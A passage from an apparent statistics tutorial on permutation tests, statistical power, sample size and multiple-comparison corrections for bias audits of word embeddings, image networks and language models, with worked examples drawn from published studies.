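The second objection is only partly right, because it is legitimate to average within a unit before shuffling, as Kong did with names in the search audit. If the target words are exchangeable, the false alarm limit holds whatever went into their scores. But the p-value does not account for uncertainty about the attribute words. Eight other words about careers and family might give a different gap, and shuffling the names does not measure that variation. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical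 model that keeps the individual similarities, and add lists of neutral words for comparison.

### From words to sentences

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the method to models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into several plain templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie." They tested seven encoders, from a simple average of GloVe vectors to the then-recent ELMo, GPT and BERT.

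May and colleagues also changed how the p-value is calculated. According to the supplementary materials for the SEAT paper, Caliskan and colleagues had in practice fitted a normal curve to 100,000 shuffled values and read the p-value from its tail, rather than counting divisions. May and colleagues found that their own data did not always follow a normal curve, so they counted every division when there were 100,000 or fewer, which covers lists of up to nine items. For longer lists, they drew 99,999 random divisions and added one for the actual labelling. They also counted ties.

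A four-word example from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak shows how much these choices can change the p-value. The association scores are 0.5 for "he", 0.3 for "man", −0.3 for "she" and −0.6 for "woman". There are six ways to divide the four words between two lists of two, and the actual division has the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The formula in the *Science* article counts only divisions with a larger gap than the actual one, so it gives a p-value of zero. The normal curve gives 0.049, which is significant at the 0.05 level. With eight or more words per list, the three methods usually agree closely.

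May and colleagues ran many tests on many models, so they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction at a significance level of 0.01. For k tests, this method compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/k, the next smallest with 0.01/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The older encoders showed many significant associations, while ELMo, GPT and BERT showed few. May and colleagues warn against interpreting a lack of evidence as a lack of bias.

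More surprisingly, they also found that nearly identical tests gave different results. One test compares how strongly math and arts words are associated with male and female terms, and another replaces math with science. The two should give similar results, but in the sentence version their p-values differ by a factor of more than a hundred for three of these four encoders.

| Encoder | Math and arts | Science and arts |
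|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| BERT | 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 10⁻³ |
| GPT | 0.89 | 10⁻⁴ |

Three tests of European-American and African-American names use word lists that get shorter from the first test to the third, so the p-values should tend to rise. In the sentence version, ELMo's p-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 10⁻⁴. May and colleagues concluded that, for some encoders, the words in a list do not form a coherent concept or cosine similarity is a poor measure. The p-value of 1 comes from a one-sided test with an effect size of −0.38, so the African-American names were closer to the pleasant words.

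Part of the instability may come from shuffling sentences instead of names. In the names test, each of the 32 names per group appears in eight sentences, and the test shuffles all 512 sentences as if they were independent, which is the same mistake as shuffling 800 copies of eight résumés.

For example, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder had an effect size of 0.52 with bare names, which was not significant at the 0.01 level. With sentences, the effect size fell to 0.32 but became significant before correction. By the formula above, the standard deviation of d under shuffling is 0.25 with 32 names per group and 0.09 with 256 sentences per group. If the eight sentences for a name have nearly the same score, the correct standard deviation is still about 0.25, and an effect of 0.32 has a p-value of about 0.10. ELMo's p-values on bare names also fell across the three tests, from 0.95 to 0.45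 to 0.08, and the choice of unit does not explain those results.

### Random words or random text

Tests on the same text can reach opposite conclusions depending on what they treat as random. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, trained embeddings on English Wikipedia and measured how much closer each occupation in a list was to eight female terms, such as "she" and "daughter", than to eight male ones. They then shuffled the sixteen gendered terms. Only two occupations remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

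Valentini and colleagues also measured bias by counting words in the same articles. They compared how likely an occupation is to appear within ten words of a female term and of a male term. For "nurse", the first probability was 3.7 times the second. They tested the logarithm of this ratio, which is nearly equal to the logarithm of an odds ratio. Its standard error is approximately

√(1/f_A + 1/f_B),

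where f_A and f_B are the numbers of times the occupation appears near female and male terms. This test found a significant bias for most occupations.

Valentini and colleagues attribute the difference to the low power of a permutation test with short word lists. That explains part of it, but the tests also address different questions. The odds-ratio test treats each co-occurrence as a random draw and keeps the sixteen terms fixed. Suppose the female and male terms are equally common, and an occupation appears 300 times near the female terms and 200 times near the male terms. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.09, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. With a tenth of the text and the same proportions, the standard error is 0.29 and the result is not significant.

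The permutation test treats each gendered term as one unit. Suppose "she" and "her" were much closer to the occupation than the other fourteen terms, which were all equally close. Then 47% of the divisions would put those two words in the same half and produce a gap as large as the actual one, so the p-value would be 0.47. More text would not lower it as long as the similarities stayed the same.

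A significant odds ratio is evidence that the association would recur in more text of the same kind, with the same sixteen terms, while a significant permutation test is evidence that the association does not depend on one or two of those terms. An occupation can therefore have a significant odds ratio but a non-significant permutation test. Both p-values rest on assumptions that are only roughly true. Co-occurrences are not independent, since an article about one nurse may repeat "she" dozens of times, so the odds-ratio test will tend to reject too often. For the permutation test, the gendered terms are not a random sample, because researchers choose them for their meaning.

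Training adds a third source of variation. In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) trained each embedding ten times and reported the lowest, median and highest results. A WEAT p-value from a single embedding does not account for this variation.

George and colleagues use the p-value to describe how well the scores separate the two word lists, not to judge statistical significance. A value of 0 means complete separation in the direction of the stereotype, 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation in the opposite direction. This can work for comparing embeddings on the same lists, but not for comparing lists of different lengths. An effect size of 0.5 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.16 with eight words per list and about 0.02 with 32.

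### Bias in an untrained network

The image version of the test replaces the word lists with sets of pictures. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, ran 39 such tests on different versions of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The baseline versions had random weights and no training, so they could not have learned a stereotype, but the tests still found many significant associations in them.

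Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that the test images themselves contributed to the social biases found in the untrained network. For 13 of these biases, they randomly rearranged the pixels in the target images and left the attribute images unchanged. This kept each target image's pixel values but removed its recognisable content. Eleven of the 13 biases remained, some with lower p-values than before, including an association of Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump with pleasant and unpleasant images.

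The likely cause is brightness. The pictures representing pleasantness were brighter than those representing unpleasantness, and the photographs of light-skinned people were brighter than those of dark-skinned people. Even a network with random weights can produce similar vectors for images of similar brightness.

In these results, one set of target images was brighter than the other, so the images were not exchangeable and the test correctly rejected the hypothesis that they were. Rejection shows that the two sets differ in their association with the attributes in this model, but it does not show why. The cause may be a learned stereotype, or it may be the lighting, like the sugar in Fisher's counterexample.

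Word lists can have the same problem. Caliskan and colleagues dropped some African-American names because they were too rare in the training text. If the remaining African-American names were also rarer than the European-American ones, and rare names tend to have different vectors from common ones, shuffling the names would not separate the effect of rarity from that of race.

An untrained network and scrambled images are useful controls. If an association also appears in them, its significance in the trained network is not evidence of learning. Learning is still possible, since a trained network may respond to both an image's brightness and its content.

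Sirotkin and colleagues also used a permutation test to compare training methods. Five of their ten networks were contrastive, meaning they were trained to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. The researchers shuffled the labels showing which networks were contrastive. At each significance threshold from 0 to 0.1, they counted the biases in each network and calculated the share of shuffles that gave a larger difference between the two groups than the real labels did. These shares averaged 0.045, which they took as evidence that contrastive networks are more biased. But the shares are p-values, and an average of p-values can fall below 0.05 more than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. Including a threshold of zero also lowers the average, because no network has any biases at that threshold, so no shuffle can give a larger difference. It would be safer to add up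 the differences over all the thresholds, use the total as a single test statistic and count shuffles that tie with the actual total.

### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Association tests are still widely used, although newer language models have largely replaced static word embeddings. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for measuring and reducing bias, includes WEAT and makes its permutation test optional, so a user can obtain an effect size without a p-value. *POLAR* (2026) applies the method to individual social media users, giving each an effect size and a p-value. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists versions for speech and generated video, and applications to clinical notes, legal opinions and two centuries of social stereotypes.

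Ono and colleagues question the use of cosine similarity in these tests. In many models, the vectors point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. The average similarity between randomly sampled vectors was 0.997 in GPT-2 and 0.192 in their GloVe embedding. Anisotropy is a problem when it affects some words more than others. A high average alone is harmless, because adding the same amount to every similarity cancels out in s(w).

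To correct for it, they centred the vectors on zero and rescaled them to vary equally in every direction, a procedure called whitening. They then repeated the ten original WEAT tests on seven models. In more than 30% of the 70 combinations, the result changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse. Some effect sizes rose and others fell.

Whitening does not use the group labels, so it does not affect the limit on false alarms. The tests with and without whitening measure different features of the embedding, and some of the changes in results may also be small shifts across the significance threshold. For the most anisotropic models, whitening improved agreement with standard word-similarity benchmarks. This is a reason to prefer it for those models, although the benchmarks do not measure bias. As with any choice of statistic, the auditor has to pick one version before seeing the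 results.

Other critics doubt that associations in an embedding predict what a model does. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found no correlation between embedding measures and biased decisions. It measures bias in the generated text instead. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may contain a social association without using it, for example when the input offers stronger legitimate evidence.

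One possible explanation is that association tests use unusually clear signals. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats these tests as attempts to detect a group marker in a model's internal representations. Detection was perfect on counterfactual material (AUC 1.0) but much weaker on realistic material (AUC 0.55 to 0.75). A bias that is obvious in a list of names may therefore be faint in a full résumé, where the name is a few words among hundreds. An auditor has to test a hiring model's résumé scores to find out whether the model favours one group.

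## Statistical power and the smallest gap a test can detect

An audit with few stimuli will usually miss a moderate gap. Suppose the model in the eight-résumé example truly favours group A by 3.5 points. With four résumés per group, the test rejects only if every résumé in one group scores higher than every résumé in the other. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, as in the toy data, that happens in about 14% of audits, which is the test's power against a 3.5-point gap.

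The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a design would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. With four résumés per group, it is about 10 points.

### The rule for two equal groups

For larger samples, a short formula replaces the exact calculation. If each group has n stimuli and the outputs within each group have variance σ², the standard error of the gap is √(2σ²/n). The shuffled gaps follow a normal curve with nearly the same spread, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

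The observed gap also varies around the true gap by one standard error. A normal variable is above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

n per group = 15.7 × σ²/δ².

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many stimuli. With 50 stimuli per group, the minimum detectable gap is √(15.7/50) = 0.56 standard deviations, which is about 2 points for the toy scores. To detect a gap of 3.5 points, the auditor needs about 16 résumés per group. The formula underestimates the detectable gap for very small samples. With four résumés per group, it gives a detectable gap of 7 points, but the exact power at 7 points is 48%.

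For yes-or-no decisions, the variance of a single decision is p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance rate. If the model accepts 50% of one group and 45% of the other, the rule becomes

n per group = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55)/0.05² ≈ 1,560,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. Telling 10% from 5% takes only about 430 per group, because rates near zero vary less. With 50 applicants per group, an auditor could just tell an acceptance rate of 50% from one of 24%.

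*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) applied the rule to an experiment on gender bias in student essays written with the help of a language model. With about 20 essays per gender in each condition, the smallest detectable gap was close to 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.5 would have taken 63 essays per gender. In the control condition, a gap of 0.66 was below the detectable size but still significant (p = 0.045), because an observed gap needs to be only 1.96 standard errors, here 0.62 standard deviations, to be significant. Because of this threshold, the significant gaps found in a small study are exaggerated. If the true gap were 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least twice the true size.

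DiCiccio and colleagues suggest choosing a sample size that makes the target gap equal to about two standard errors. With that sample size, a true gap as large as the target would be significant in only about half of audits, because the observed gap is as likely to be below the true one as above it. Raising the power from 50% to 80% means making the target gap equal to 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes about twice as many stimuli.

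### What pairing saves

If the auditor scores matched pairs, the difference within a pair has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The required number of pairs is therefore

n pairs = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × σ²/δ².

If paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, the test needs only a tenth as many items per group as it would without pairing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same method for comparing two language models on the same questions. Miller's worked example gives a one-third reduction in variance for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula it illustrates gives a reduction of one half.

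The scores in the four matched pairs of résumés have a correlation of 0.98. Pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 2.5 points to 0.5, so the 3.5-point gap is seven standard errors from zero. The sign-flip test still cannot reach significance with only four pairs. The same problem occurs when the formula replaces 50 items per group with five pairs, because the test needs at least six.

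An auditor who pairs the stimuli should use the pairing in every calculation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models' decisions, with gaps of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, and bases its power analysis on McNemar's test for matched pairs. But it calculates the 95% confidence interval for each gap (the range of true gaps compatible with the data at the 5% level) with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for independent groups. This may explain why 17 of the 52 intervals are wide enough to include zero.

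### An audit with 24,024 pairs per model

When decisions on matched pairs are yes-or-no, only pairs whose two members get different decisions add to the variance. If D of N pairs differ in this way and the gap is small, the gap's standard error is about √D/N, so the minimum detectable gap is 2.80 × √D/N. Gao and colleagues publish these counts for all fourteen models in their hiring audit, and the table applies the formula to six of them.

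| Model | Pairs with different decisions | Observed gap (points) | Minimum detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 | 0.67, favouring Black names | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 895 | 0.16, not significant | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 2.12, favouring white names | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,942 | 0.37, favouring Black names | 0.51 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2,803 | 0.16, not significant | 0.62 |
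| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 | 3.01, favouring Black names | 0.70 |

The significant gaps in the audit run from about 0.4 to 3.0 points, and an audit of 50 applicants per group would have missed nearly all of them. Even this audit barely detected the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 0.37 points against a cutoff of 0.36. If the true gap is that small, a second audit of the same size would have about an even chance of detecting it.

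Most of the test's precision comes from pairing, because the decisions within a pair had a correlation of about 0.92. GPT-4o-mini accepted 48% of the candidates and treated the two profiles differently in 908 pairs, so the smallest detectable gap was 0.35 percentage points. With 24,024 unrelated profiles per group, the smallest detectable gap would have been 1.3 points, and detecting a 0.35-point gap would have taken over 300,000 profiles per group.

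Earlier studies can help an auditor decide which gap is worth detecting. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American employers that found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names. If a model accepts about half of all candidates, an unpaired audit needs about 15,300 profiles per group to detect a gap that small.

### Finding power by simulation

The formulas assume large samples, roughly normal averages and independent units. When these assumptions are doubtful, or when the statistic is something other than a difference in means, the auditor can simulate the whole audit:

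1. Take scores from a small pilot study, or choose a distribution that the scores could plausibly follow.
2. Draw an artificial data set of the planned size, with labels unrelated to the scores.
3. Add a gap of known size, such as 2 points, to every group A score.
4. Run the complete permutation test and record whether the p-value is at most 0.05.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The share of rejections is the power.
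6. Change the size of the gap or the sample until the power reaches 80%.

The steps after the pilot don't require querying the model. With 2,000 data sets and 999 shuffles each, the computer calculates the statistic about two million times. A power estimate of 80% then has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

For yes-or-no outputs, the auditor changes some rejections in group A to acceptances instead of adding points. If several outputs share a name or a paraphrase, step 2 has to draw all the outputs that share it together. Otherwise the simulated data will be less noisy than the real data, and the estimated power will be too high.

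The auditor should also run the simulation with a gap of zero to measure the false alarm rate. DiCiccio and colleagues did this with 10,000 artificial data sets and found that an unstudentized test of false negative rates rejected far too often.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates power either from the normal formula for two proportions or by simulation. The simulation accounts for the fact that two models often fail on the same difficult items. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) simulates a complete search for features of test items that correlate with a model's errors, including the rules for selecting and confirming a finding. A method that reliably recovers large effects in simulation may still miss a single moderate one, so the auditor has to simulate the gap size that matters.

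### Selection rates and error rates

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, extend the rule to groups of different sizes and to error rates. The total number of people is

n = 7.85 × (v_A/w + v_B/(1 − w))/(δ − t)²,

where w is the share of the sample from group A, δ is the true gap and t is the largest gap the auditor is willing to tolerate, which can be zero. The variances v_A and v_B depend on the measure:

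| Measure | Variance v in one group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate s (for demographic parity) | s(1 − s) |
| False negative rate f | f(1 − f)/P |
| False positive rate g | g(1 − g)/(1 − P) |

Here P is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive. The formulas divide by P or 1 − P because an error rate uses only one class of outcomes. If 5% of patients have a disease, a hospital has to collect data on about 20 patients for each one who counts towards the false negative rate.

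For example, suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and a model turns down 10% of the qualified applicants in group A and 15% in group B. The variances are 0.09/0.6 = 0.15 and 0.1275/0.3 = 0.425. With equal numbers from each group and no tolerance, the auditor needs about 3,610 people to detect this gap, of whom about 1,625 are qualified.

Two changes reduce that number. The best split makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its standard deviation √v. Here that means taking 37% of the sample from group A, which lowers the total by only 6%, to about 3,390. The reduction is larger if the auditor already knows who is qualified and needs to collect only the model's predictions, because 683 qualified applicants from each group are then enough.

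Testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, rather than zero, requires a larger sample. Showing that a true gap of 5 points exceeds a tolerance of 2 points takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many people as showing that it exceeds zero.

In an example with a model that predicts income from US census data, Singh and colleagues find that comparing true positive rates requires about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates. Their formula overestimates the number of people needed by 27% because it uses a factor of 7.85, which is for a two-sided test, while the test they describe is one-sided. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a factor of only 6.18.

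### Small subgroups

Groups in real data are rarely the same size, and the smaller one limits how small a gap the test can detect. With 50 people in each group, the smallest detectable gap is 0.56 standard deviations. If one group stays at 50 and the other grows without limit, that gap shrinks only to 2.80/√50, or 0.40. This affects audits of intersectional subgroups, such as Black women over 45, because every added attribute divides the sample again.

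Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the smallest subgroup in which a test could show a disadvantage at the 5% level. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least six members of a subgroup of ten for the disadvantage to be significant. That minimum rises to eight at an overall rate of 40%, and to nine at 50%. If the model rejects 90% of people overall, a subgroup of fewer than 35 cannot show a significant disadvantage, even if the model rejects all of its members.

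If a model rejects 90% of people and treats a subgroup like everyone else, the chance that it rejects all members of a subgroup of ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For a subgroup of 35, the chance is about 2.5%, the usual cutoff in each direction for a two-sided test. Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation for small subgroups, and a normal approximation only if the subgroup and everyone outside it each have at least 30 acceptances and 30 rejections.

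A test above the limit can still have low power. Suppose a model's true rejection rate is 70% for a subgroup of ten people and 50% overall. The audit detects this 20-point gap only if the model rejects at least nine of the ten, which has a 15% chance of happening, so it would miss the gap 85% of the time. The subgroup would need about 47 people for 80% power.

### The detection threshold for a linear probe

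Sample size also limits audits of a model's internal representations. An auditor can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a person's group from the model's representation of a text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* derives how many texts the auditor needs to distinguish the probe's performance from guessing.

If the representations contain no information about the group, the probe's AUC on n held-out texts, half from each group, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power can detect an AUC that exceeds 0.5 by e if

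n ≥ (1.645 + 0.84)²/(3e²) ≈ 2.06/e².

With 100 texts, the smallest detectable AUC is 0.64, and with 300 it is 0.58. An AUC of 0.55 takes about 820 texts.

In ordinary text, many sentences have no group marker, such as "he" or "she", and the best possible AUC falls as the share of marked texts, q, falls. Let s be the distance between the two groups' representations in standard deviations. When the signal is weak, the smallest detectable share is about

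q = 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.84)/(s√n),

or, solved for the number of texts, n ≈ 26/(sq)². For s = 1 and a share of 30%, that is about 290 texts. Halving the share of marked texts quadruples the number needed.

This weak-signal formula does not apply to the explicit markers in the paper's experiments, where s ranged from about 8 to 40. At such distances, the best AUC depends only on the share of marked texts, q, and is close to 0.5 + q(2 − q)/2. With 300 texts, the paper's threshold is a share of 5% to 6%, at which the test has 50% power. For 80% power, the share has to be about 9%.

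These thresholds assume the best possible probe. Probes trained on artificial data needed marked shares 2 to 2.5 times as large, because training on a weak signal introduces errors. Cross-validation, in which the auditor repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, also made the AUC more variable than the formula assumes. The paper therefore multiplies the standard deviation by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of texts needed. Treating five random splits of the same data as independent tests raised the false alarm rate to between 22% and 37%.

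### Where to spend the queries

An auditor with a fixed number of queries can test more stimuli or query the model repeatedly about each one. Let v_s be the variance between stimuli and v_a the variance between repeated answers to the same stimulus. With n stimuli and K answers to each, the variance of a group's average is

(v_s + v_a/K)/n.

If the total number of queries for the group is fixed at Q = nK, this equals (K × v_s + v_a)/Q, which is smallest when K is 1. So for the same number of queries, new stimuli are at least as good as repeats.

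Miller gives an example in which the variance among repeated answers to the same question is twice the variance between questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Using two or four times as many questions instead would reduce it by half or three quarters. Repeated answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, however many are collected.

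Collecting repeated answers to each stimulus makes more sense when stimuli are expensive. If writing a stimulus costs as much as c queries, the best number of answers per stimulus is √(c × v_a/v_s), or one if the formula gives less than one, where v_a is the variance between answers to the same stimulus and v_s is the variance between stimuli. With c = 9 and equal variances, the best number is three.

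*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation shift a language model's judgments, shows how little repeated use of the same items can add. It has 8,387 observations but only 63 items, and observations of the same item have a correlation of 0.066. The standard correction for clusters divides the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × correlation,

where m is the average number of observations per item, here 133. This leaves the equivalent of about 870 independent observations. More observations of the same 63 items could never raise that figure above 63/0.066, or about 955. *AMEL* tests at a significance level of 0.05/22 and gives its smallest detectable effect as 0.10 standard deviations. The usual calculation gives 0.13, which is still below the observed effect of 0.17.

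Helm and Priebe compared two ways of allocating the same number of queries in their experiment on sneakers and boots. The table shows the power with 50 personas for seven of the ten models.

| Model | 5 paraphrases, 20 repeats | 20 paraphrases, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 7% |
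| Qwen3 14B | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 90% |

With five paraphrases, increasing the repeats from five to 20 added almost no power. An exact two-sided sign-flip test could not have rejected at all with five paraphrases, but that would only widen the difference. Helm and Priebe also simulated eight ways of dividing a budget among personas, paraphrases and repeats. In nearly every setting, the best split had equal numbers of personas and repeats, and ten times as many paraphrases. The corresponding advice for a hiring audit is to use more names.

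Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models that answered the same questions and separated the variance due to question difficulty from the variance between repeated answers. Pairing the models' results by question removes most of the variation in difficulty, so the variation between repeated answers was usually the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 points with it. Averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

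Some hiring audits submit each résumé under two names. If the names have nearly the same effect on every résumé, most of the noise comes from variation in the model's answers to the same query, and repeating a query increases power almost as much as adding a résumé. It never increases power more, so the case for repeats is strongest when the set of résumés is fixed or hard to extend.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between answers, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make stimuli differ more. For example, if the chance of a yes is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the stimuli, its variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain yes and every other chance becomes a certain no, which triples the variance to 1/4. When the model answers in one word and the auditor can see the probability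 of each word, it is better to analyse the probability of "yes", which removes sampling noise without changing the model's settings.

### Testing many gaps at once

Testing subgroups that combine several attributes increases the number of tests. The COMPAS data set on criminal defendants, which Ferrara and colleagues use, has six racial categories, three age groups and two sexes, or 36 combinations. If a model treated all 36 subgroups alike and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time.

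The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 36 tests, the level becomes 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, and the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 3.20 standard errors. The required sample is then about 2.1 times as large, which is the ratio (3.20 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)². The lower significance level also requires more shuffles and more matched pairs, since the number of each limits how small the p-value can be.

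| Tests | Sample size compared with one test | Minimum number of shuffles | Minimum number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 6 |
| 14 | 1.8 | 279 | 10 |
| 36 | 2.1 | 719 | 11 |
| 1,386 | 3.2 | 27,719 | 16 |

The 14 tests correspond to the models in the audit by Gao and colleagues, and the 1,386 to the comparisons in the pain study by Young and Matthews. The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests, so an audit can include many comparisons if the auditor plans for them. If the auditor plans for a single test and then corrects for 36, power against the same gap falls from 80% to about 35%.

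The Benjamini–Hochberg method loses less power than Bonferroni because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The auditor sorts the p-values of k tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/k, and calls it and all smaller ones significant. With 36 tests, the threshold for the twelfth smallest p-value is 0.017, compared with 0.0014 under Bonferroni. The gain in power is greatest when many gaps are real. In the probe study, 162 of 216 results were significant before correction, 159 under Benjamini–Hochberg and 109 under Bonferroni. The method suits a search for groups that deserve a closer look, where a few false leads are acceptable. If a vendor would fail the audit because of a single significant gap, the auditor should limit the chance of any false alarm.

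A permutation test can correct for multiple comparisons with less loss of power than Bonferroni when the comparisons are correlated. In every shuffle, the auditor computes all 36 studentized gaps and records only the largest absolute value. The adjusted p-value for a comparison is the share of shuffles whose largest gap is at least as large as the observed gap in that comparison, with the actual labelling counted as one of the shuffles. If the comparisons are independent, the cutoff is almost the same as Bonferroni's. The cutoff is lower if they are strongly correlated (for example, a score, a salary estimate and an interview decision for the same résumés), because their largest gaps tend to occur in the same shuffles. A few thousand shuffles are enough, because the auditor no longer has to estimate a tiny probability for each comparison.

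This max-statistic method can go wrong with more than two groups. Shuffling all the labels together tests whether every group is alike. If group A differs from groups B and C, the shuffles also mix A's outputs into the comparison between B and C, so the cutoff for that comparison may be wrong. The method is safest with two groups and several outputs, where each shuffle moves all of a résumé's outputs together.

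Some audits cover too many subgroups to list. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate limits on the gaps in a collection of groups. These limits hold for all the groups at once, even if the collection is infinite. An auditor can use them to flag groups for which a model performs badly and to certify groups for which it performs well enough.

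## What a non-significant result does and does not show

In the eight-résumé audit, the 3.5-point gap has a p-value of 0.23, so it is not unusual among the gaps that shuffling produces. The best single estimate of the true gap is still 3.5 points, and the non-significant result does not show that the true gap is zero or even small.

### Seven possible explanations

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
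| There is no gap | See whether a confidence interval contains only negligible gaps |
| There are too few stimuli | Compare the minimum detectable gap with the smallest gap that matters |
| The statistic cannot respond to this kind of gap | Add such a gap to the outputs and rerun the test |
| The shuffled gaps are too spread out | Match the shuffle to the design and studentize the statistic |
| Opposite effects cancel out | Calculate the gap separately for each job or type of prompt, chosen in advance |
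| The outputs are stuck at a floor or ceiling | Change something that should matter, such as a qualification, and see whether the output moves |
| The model did not register the cue | Ask the model which group the name suggests, or use a more explicit cue |

Research on basketball illustrates the problem of small samples. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had university players take 100 shots each and tested whether they scored more often after a run of hits than after a run of misses. They found no significant evidence of streaks, and belief in the "hot hand" became a textbook example of a fallacy. Ritzwoller and colleagues recount that the test statistic averages below zero even when every shot is independent, which hid some of the evidence for streaks. A permutation test accounts for this bias because the statistic has the same bias when computed on shuffled shots. The test gives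 one player a p-value of 0.0008, but without that player, the data are again insufficient to reject independence. The experiment was also too small to detect streaks of a realistic size, so it was never good evidence against the hot hand.

A shuffle that ignores the design can also hide a gap. Suppose an auditor tests eight matched pairs of résumés, with each of the four score pairs from the earlier example occurring twice. All eight differences favour group A, so the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/256, or 0.008. If the auditor instead shuffles all 16 labels as though the résumés were unrelated, the differences in quality between pairs widen the null distribution, and the p-value rises to about 0.06.

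*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gives an example of a ceiling effect. Four language models judged résumés for 14 jobs in India, and some versions of the résumés lacked required qualifications. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. A name probably matters less than three missing qualifications, so an audit of these decisions would find no gap even if names changed the scores. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave lower scores for 13 of the 14 jobs when two required qualifications were missing, but was no less likely to shortlist the candidate for any of them.

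Rankings can also fail to vary. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the name, and allowed ties. The models tied the copies every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to use applications of varying quality. They also note that a small gap could mean that a model barely detects what the names signal, which they did not measure.

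It is harder to tell whether opposite effects have cancelled out. Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference in scores. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, from the first group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron gave another résumé 78 points under a surname from a protected group and 55 under a control surname. These pairs show that scores can vary widely between names, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results. When each résumé is scored under 80 names, some pairs will differ greatly even if caste has no effect. To find out whether caste has opposite effects in different jobs, an auditor would have to test the score gap between the two groups for each job, using new names.

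### How much a non-significant result changes the odds

How far a non-significant result should lower the probability of a gap depends on the test's power. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a gap of a given size or no gap at all. If there is no gap, a 5% test gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. If there is a gap, it does so with a probability of 1 − power. The probability of a gap after a non-significant result is therefore

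(1 − power) / (1 − power + 0.95).

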